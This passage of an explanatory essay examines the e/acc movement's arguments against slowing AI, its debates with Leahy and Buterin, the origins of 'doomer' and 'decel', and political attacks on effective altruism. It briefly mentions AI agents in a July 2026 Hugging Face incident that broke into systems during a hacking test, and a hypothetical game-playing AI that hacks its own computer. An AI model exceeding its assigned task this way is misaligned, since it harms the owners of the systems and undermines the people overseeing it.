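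If a design is too dangerous to publish, so is an AI that will produce it on request. The viewer thought Leahy was setting a trap. A commenter thought Leahy had found the main disagreement, but that F-16s weren't a great example. The commenter was right about F-16s, because building one also requires an aircraft factory. A virus that one trained person could make in a small laboratory would have been a better example.

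Verdon said on Manifold that the way to counter bad uses of AI is to give defenders better AI. How well that works depends on the field. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, and an AI that finds security holes is as useful to defenders as to attackers. But vaccines take months to make and distribute, and a virus can keep spreading in that time.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about software. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The use of open models supports Leahy's case, since the tools Verdon wants to spread are already reaching criminals. Verdon can reply that restricting a model doesn't keep it from criminals either, since they can get resold access.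 He can also point to the agency's judgement that the attacks weren't novel and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, though none of this is reassuring about biological viruses.

Axios reported the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than those they sell, and that many of their employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Verdon has warned for years about a few firms having much better AI than everyone else. But no law forced the companies to hold these models back, so the gap opened in the competitive market he trusts to prevent it. Publishing the models would end the companies' advantage, but it would also give everyone systems that their makers have found hard to control.

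### Rivals who won't slow down

Verdon told a documentary maker on Manifold that if America and China agreed to a pause, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there is too much to gain. He had told Fridman in 2023 that movements for slower growth serve "our adversaries more than it serves us". His example was Germany, where green campaigns helped to close nuclear power stations and, he said, left the country dependent on Russian oil.

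A country that gives up an important technology when others don't runs a serious risk, but Germany is a weak example. Its most damaging dependence was on Russian gas, and most of that gas was used to heat buildings and supply industry, which its nuclear reactors mostly didn't do. Rivalry is a strong argument against a one-sided American pause.

E/acc's case against an agreed pause depends on how easily a country could cheat. Verdon complained to Fridman that the hardware supply chain relies on too few companies, so whoever captures one can control the industry. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This concentration would also help inspectors, because a huge order of chips and the power stations to run them are hard to hide. Inspection will get harder as AI gets cheaper. Verdon hopes his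 own company's hardware will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt, which would make a secret project far easier to hide. If he is right, governments that want an agreement they can verify should make one soon.

Hsu put the strongest form of the objection to Verdon. He argued that if Singapore keeps building AI while everyone else stops, Singapore wins, so controlling AI would require a world government with power over every laboratory. Verdon added that it would also need power over "every person in a basement". Both men compared the result to *Dune*, the science-fiction series in which building a thinking machine is punishable by death. The objection is powerful against a permanent worldwide ban, but much weaker against a temporary limit on the largest training projects, which only a handful of companies can afford.

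The argument from rivalry is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's case for open source, because people in China can download an open model as easily as Americans can. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI power between any two companies or countries. By that reasoning, a commanding American lead would be dangerous too, and a pause that both sides could verify would preserve the balance he wants.

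### Grow or die

Verdon says that a civilisation has to "accelerate or die". He argues that people cooperate when there is more to share each year and fight when there is less, and that a civilisation that stops experimenting can't adapt when conditions change. He asked Hsu to picture an asteroid approaching two Earths, one that keeps accelerating and one that has settled into a controlled dark age, and said that only the first could stop it.

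This argument is persuasive over thousands of years. But asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strike roughly once every 100 million years, so a four-year delay would add a risk of about one in 25 million. Slowing development of the most advanced AI models also wouldn't stop growth in medicine or energy, or take away the AI people already have.

Leahy replied that growth itself can be dangerous. According to the viewer's notes, he said that if you keep rolling dice and never remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death". For example, a technology might double the size of civilisation with probability 90% and destroy it with probability 10%. On average each gamble multiplies civilisation by 1.8, so somebody who cares only about expected growth should take it every time. After 20 gambles the expected size is more than 100,000 times the original, but the chance that civilisation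 has survived is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Verdon told Hsu that he wants to maximise how long civilisation persists, and someone with that aim should refuse the gamble.

The viewer thought Leahy was attacking a position nobody held, since people could stop when AI became dangerous. Verdon seemed to agree. When Leahy said society needed better policy and institutions, Verdon replied that "we should do all that", but it was "far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be, and Verdon could say only that it wasn't now.

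The viewer suggested that it would probably be time to slow down if an AI told to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* instead hacked the computer it was running on. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came fairly close to this, but those agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into things was closer to their assigned task than it would be for an AI playing *Minecraft*.

Waiting for clear danger also assumes that governments can act quickly once they see it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in only four years, AI went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

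### Buterin's middle course

Vitalik Buterin is a harder opponent for e/acc because he shares its fear of concentrated power and much of its enthusiasm for technology. He debated Verdon in March 2026 in the a16z crypto show episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Both favour open source and want control of AI spread widely. They disagree about whether people can steer acceleration and whether people should ever slow it.

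Buterin's d/acc covers many defensive and decentralising technologies. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) ended a day on subjects such as defence against biological threats, secure cryptography, decentralised AI and physical resilience. In a 2026 tweet that Erdscribe quotes, Buterin describes his approach to AGI as "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration".

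Verdon thinks this kind of choice is impossible. When Hsu suggested that doomers would happily accept all the variety Verdon likes if they could avoid the disasters, he replied that disruptive inventions come from the same extremes, so "you can't make that trade." But the trade is clearly possible for some technologies. Better air filters in public buildings, for example, would make an epidemic less deadly without preventing anyone from inventing anything. It is much less clear that the trade is possible for AGI, because the same general ability could design a vaccine or a virus.

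Buterin and Verdon also disagree about timing. According to Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. This position lies between the two options Verdon presents, full speed and never. But Buterin also doubted whether humanity can choose the slower path, a difficulty Verdon repeatedly raises.

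Behind this lies a disagreement about growth. Under the steady exponential growth that Verdon expects, a company that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. Buterin pointed out to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. A simple case is $dx/dt=x^2$, in which a more capable AI improves itself proportionally faster. The solution is

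$$x(t)=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0t}.$$

If one company starts at 1.1 and another at 1, the first will have grown a hundredfold by the time the second has grown tenfold, and its lead will have gone from 10% to a factor of eleven. Open-source AI that trails slightly behind protects well against monopoly under Verdon's assumptions but poorly under Buterin's.

Buterin also suggested, in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), that if liability rules proved too weak, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Verdon's Second Amendment for computing is meant to stop governments from having that kind of control.

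### Pause or pace?

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. A few months earlier Verdon had praised Musk on Manifold for preaching "straight up e/acc gospel".

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would require leading labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

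The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A waiting period holds back whoever is ahead and gives everyone else time to catch up, so a company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to ask for one. It is also a rule with a single setting, the kind Verdon said he might accept. Testing and inspection cost money, but small start-ups won't pay if the requirements apply only to the leading labs. The power to block training is more worrying, because officials who are close to a few companies could use it against a challenger. Verdon's warnings about government and big firms growing too friendly apply directly to this power.

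Opponents of a pause aren't always arguing with the people who want limits. Eddy Lazzarin of a16z, who led the conversation between Buterin and Verdon, also appears in the firm's *The Case Against an AI Pause*, which is listed beside its repost of that debate, *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026). But Amodei, who wants limits, also opposes a general pause, and a case against stopping AI altogether doesn't show that a company should never have to wait 90 days.

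Company bosses who ask for limits on themselves may be frightened, or they may be Andreessen's bootleggers, who want to stop rivals from catching up. It is hard to tell which, because they would say the same things in public either way. The employees Axios described in November are better evidence that the fear is real, because they were saying that the strongest models weren't safe to sell, even though many AI company staff own shares that would gain value from those sales.

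## How did "doomer" and "decel" become insults, and why were effective altruists the enemy?

E/acc supporters were calling people with such fears "doomers" and "decels" long before the fears spread inside AI companies. They borrowed "doomer" and seem to have made up "decel".

In the 2000s, people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilisation called themselves doomers. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon "Doomer", a young man in a black woolly hat who smokes and has given up on the future. Climate campaigners used the word for people who thought it was too late to prevent collapse. In all three uses, a doomer is someone who has stopped trying to prevent disaster.

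That fits AI-risk advocates badly. A few are close to despair, but most are trying to prevent the catastrophe. Someone with Carlsmith's p(doom) of 5 or 10% thinks it probably won't happen.

It is hard to say who first used "doomer" as an insult. In his *Notes* from July 2022, Beff Jezos used neither "doomer" nor "decel", and called his opponents "AGI alarmists" and "proponents of deceleration". By August 2023, "doomer" was familiar enough for Emmett Shear, a technology executive who would briefly run OpenAI that November, to apply it to himself in a tweet. He added that he was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI (reproduced in Dazed, 2023).

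### Where "decel" came from

One of the earliest datable uses of "decel" is in *Don't be a decel*, which the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote for Noahpinion in early October 2023. He introduced it as derogatory slang from the e/acc community, so the word must be somewhat older. He then applied it beyond AI, to people who oppose vaccines and solar power, and called the anti-nuclear campaign of the 1970s "perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times".

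More people learned the word through the crisis at OpenAI that November. Alex Wilhelm, whom ForkLog names as the writer, explained in TechCrunch on 20 November 2023 that decels often work in technology and still want new AI, but "just want to be more careful about it". Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) quoted him when it listed "decel" in July 2024, beside "e/acc" and "slop". It defines a decel as someone who expects fast-moving technology to cause very serious problems and wants to slow it down deliberately, but it doesn't mention that the word is an insult.

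To many readers, "decel" sounds like "incel", the name for men who resent women because they can't find a sexual partner. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, says that "decel" is "presumably" a play on "incel", but no source confirms that the echo was intended. Engineers shortened "deceleration" to "decel" long before e/acc existed, so the word could have come from there alone. But by 2022 people on tech Twitter were already adding "-cel" to other words to make insults, such as "wordcel" for someone who is good only with words, so it is very likely that someone noticed the resemblance.

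The variant "safetycel", for someone who worries about AI safety, echoes "incel" more obviously than "decel" does, because "safety" has nothing to do with slowing down. Its origin is unclear. It also changes who is being insulted, since a person can work on AI safety without wanting to delay AI.

"Decel" blurs the same distinction. Its users apply it to at least four positions that have little in common.

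| Position | Wants a smaller economy? | Wants the most advanced AI delayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Degrowth | Yes, in rich countries | Often, but AI isn't the main concern |
| Regulation of AI, such as compulsory testing | No | Only as long as it takes to comply |
| The pause proposed in an open letter of March 2023 | No | Yes, for at least six months |
| More research on AI safety | No | Not necessarily |

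Verdon treats these positions as related. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "parasitic ideologies" had filled a spiritual vacuum, and that e/acc calls the pattern they share the "decel mind virus complex". Earlier in the interview, he moved from degrowth to Germany's nuclear closures to slowing AI in about a minute. The positions do resemble each other, since their supporters all think some kind of progress needs restraint. But an argument against shrinking the economy isn't an argument against testing an AI model before release, and using a single word for both makes that easy to forget.

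Verdon is also less hostile to AI safety than words like "doomer" and "decel" suggest. He told Fridman that if nobody were working on it, he would probably support it himself. He complained that the subject had too much influence and gave a pretext to people who wanted central control.

### Why effective altruists?

E/acc picked effective altruists as its enemy partly because the two movements were competing for the same people. Many effective altruists love technology as e/acc does, so Smith's vaccine sceptics and solar opponents would have made easier enemies. But EA was fashionable and well funded in Silicon Valley when e/acc began in 2022. Verdon told Fridman that he wanted a movement opposed to "the mainstream narrative that was taking over". In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés compares the change from EA to e/acc to a new season in fast fashion.

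EA's reputation then collapsed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's best-known donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Accelerationists could now attack the argument about AI risk by pointing out that he had funded some of the work behind it.

In the *Notes*, Beff Jezos had been more precise, criticising only the "anti-AGI factions of EA". He was right to specify factions, because much of EA is concerned with malaria or farm animals. Verdon even said in a 2023 interview, which Torres quotes, that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". But the distinction didn't last, and by November 2023 the writer Cory Doctorow, who belongs to neither camp, glossed "Effective Altruism" simply as "doomers" in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*.

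Verdon also objected on political grounds. He told Fridman that supporters of AI safety had proposed a "global panopticon", and that no amount of control would satisfy them because one could always ask for a little more safety. He may have been thinking of Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2019 that if some future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation, perhaps only extremely thorough surveillance could prevent it. Bostrom was exploring a hypothetical, and most effective altruists have never asked for such surveillance. But the worry isn't silly, and it explains why someone who fears tyranny more than rogue AI would see effective altruists as dangerous rather than merely gloomy.

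Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* has a longer list of enemies, which he describes as bad ideas, not bad people. They include "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics, "trust and safety", risk management and degrowth. The list doesn't name EA, but it treats worry about human extinction as part of the same campaign as a company's environmental targets, much as "decel" does.

This breadth helped e/acc spread. The New Atlantis points out that many technologists who adopted it had nothing to do with AI. They were tired of public suspicion of their industry in general, and e/acc gave them a response.

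The hostility was partly a tactic. Verdon told Fridman that social media rewards polarisation, and that e/acc "is literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that people can later have a conversation and "find an optimum together". He said jokes helped because it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog and take yourself seriously. Some conversation followed, including his debates with Leahy and Buterin. But followers who have heard for a year that the other side has a mind virus are unlikely to expect much from talking to it.

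### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Eight hours later, according to The Independent, a young AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis posted "We really are at war now" and blamed doomers. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, also quotes the Beff Jezos account: "This was always their plan. Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." Jezos advised founders to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly". Altman returned within a week, and Verdon told Fridman the following month that "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology."

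None of them knew why the board had acted. Its statement suggested that Altman had been "less than candid" with the directors but, as CJR noted, didn't say about what. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) reported only rumours that involved his side projects or claimed he was selling products too fast to consider their safety.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that he had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. On her account, safety mattered mainly as one of the subjects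 on which the directors felt they couldn't believe him.

Verdon hadn't invented the connection to EA, since Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, did have ties to it. But some of the pressure was directed against EA. According to the Gwern.net newsletter for November 2023, Altman had already tried to remove a board member, and executives told the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that the real purpose of the attempt was to increase the company's "independence" from effective altruism.

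"Infiltrate" is also a strange word for what EA did at OpenAI, because an EA-linked funder reportedly helped to pay for the company. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave it $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

Verdon drew a better lesson from the episode when he told Fridman that a couple of board members had enough power to bring down the whole organisation. That is a reasonable objection to how OpenAI was set up, and it would apply equally if the directors had been accelerationists.

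### An inch apart

Torres thinks the quarrel is between two closely related ideologies. On a five-foot-wide map of the relevant ideologies, Torres writes, e/acc and EA would be about an inch apart, while researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, would be about three feet away.

The comparison is specifically between e/acc and longtermism, the part of EA that gives great weight to people in the far future. Longtermists and e/acc supporters both want civilisation to grow, spread into space and use far more energy. Both fear stagnation and can accept successors who aren't biological. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded EA, has argued that if future people live well enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Both groups also want to maximise something, energy use for e/acc supporters and value for longtermists.

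Torres groups both movements with transhumanism, rationalism and other techno-utopian ideas under the acronym TESCREAL. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* criticizes this grouping, arguing that wanting to build a better world is not sinister and does not make a movement a religion, and that Torres relies heavily on the group's taste for wild thought experiments.

The comparison with e/acc holds up without the acronym, but the small remaining difference matters a great deal. Two people who want the same future among the stars will still disagree completely about what to do next year if one of them thinks the next step could kill everybody. Shear made the point more rudely in an interview quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*. "EA and e/acc are mostly the same people," he said, and they differ only on whether it is a problem if humanity gets wiped out. That is unfair to the many e/acc supporters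 who think the risk is tiny.

Doctorow complained in 2023 that both camps were in "vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid", the idea that language models might lead to superhuman machines. That idea looks much less stupid in 2026 than it did then.

Some LessWrong users reply instead that e/acc was always small and that its opponents and the press made it look big. Verdon's account had only just reached 50,000 followers when Forbes named him, a small following for a movement said to be taking over Silicon Valley. But Andreessen had already adopted the movement's language, and within two years it had reached the White House.

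### From Twitter to the Department of War

During the OpenAI crisis, David Sacks, then a venture capitalist, wanted Altman reinstated and the board replaced by founders and investors. He later became President Trump's AI adviser. In November 2025 he wrote that public distrust of AI wasn't organic, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded by EA billionaires. Fortune (2025) puts the alleged plot at $1 billion and names Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as backers. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of organisations that want strict AI rules or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

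The money is real, and it is fair to ask who pays for a campaign, but that doesn't mean the money created the distrust. Smith, who has no sympathy for decels, had already noticed in 2023 that the public mainly feared losing jobs to AI, which is not a major concern of effective altruists.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes this as a common view among Trump officials at the time. But in May 2026 more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, sent him a letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the origins of Humans First, the group behind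 the letter, which made some Trump allies suspect that the group was a front for them. 404 Media used the insult "decel" for Trump himself in the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

The Trump administration took up the attack on EA in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower AI development. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that talk of AI taking over was "a hoax". The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

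*P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), a student newspaper article, reports that on 16 September an account linked to the department added that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The wording fits the slogan Scribner had reported from the department the day before. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes such posts as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

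A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were presenting Dario Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to EA, but Amodei has never called himself an effective altruist.

Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to start EA, replied in October on his newsletter, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He pointed out that effective altruists, through the charity evaluator GiveWell, had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to someone who thinks EA is a plot against AI, but it doesn't address whether the part of EA that works on AI is right.

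### Who is a decel now?

Smith counted even people who fear for their jobs as part of the decel trend. He wrote in Noahpinion that this fear was almost everywhere in public discussion of AI, and that Republicans and Democrats differed only slightly. If "decel" covers all of these people, it applies to far more than one side of a dispute within the technology industry.

Cambridge's definition is narrower because it requires a wish to slow progress deliberately, and some people who think AI is moving too fast may trust the government even less than they trust AI companies. "Doomer" fits even less well, since someone can want AI to slow down because of jobs, schools or electricity bills without ever having thought about extinction.

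The labels no longer separate the people who build AI from the people who fear it. During the OpenAI crisis, The Free Press called Altman the "poster boy" for the accelerationist side, and Lichtenberg described Musk as the surprising leader of the doomers. In September 2026, Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the administration called its campaign against effective altruists a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The choice of target makes political sense. Mocking everyone who worries about AI would insult some of Trump's own loyalists, including Bannon, whereas effective altruists number only tens of thousands worldwide, by Singer's count.
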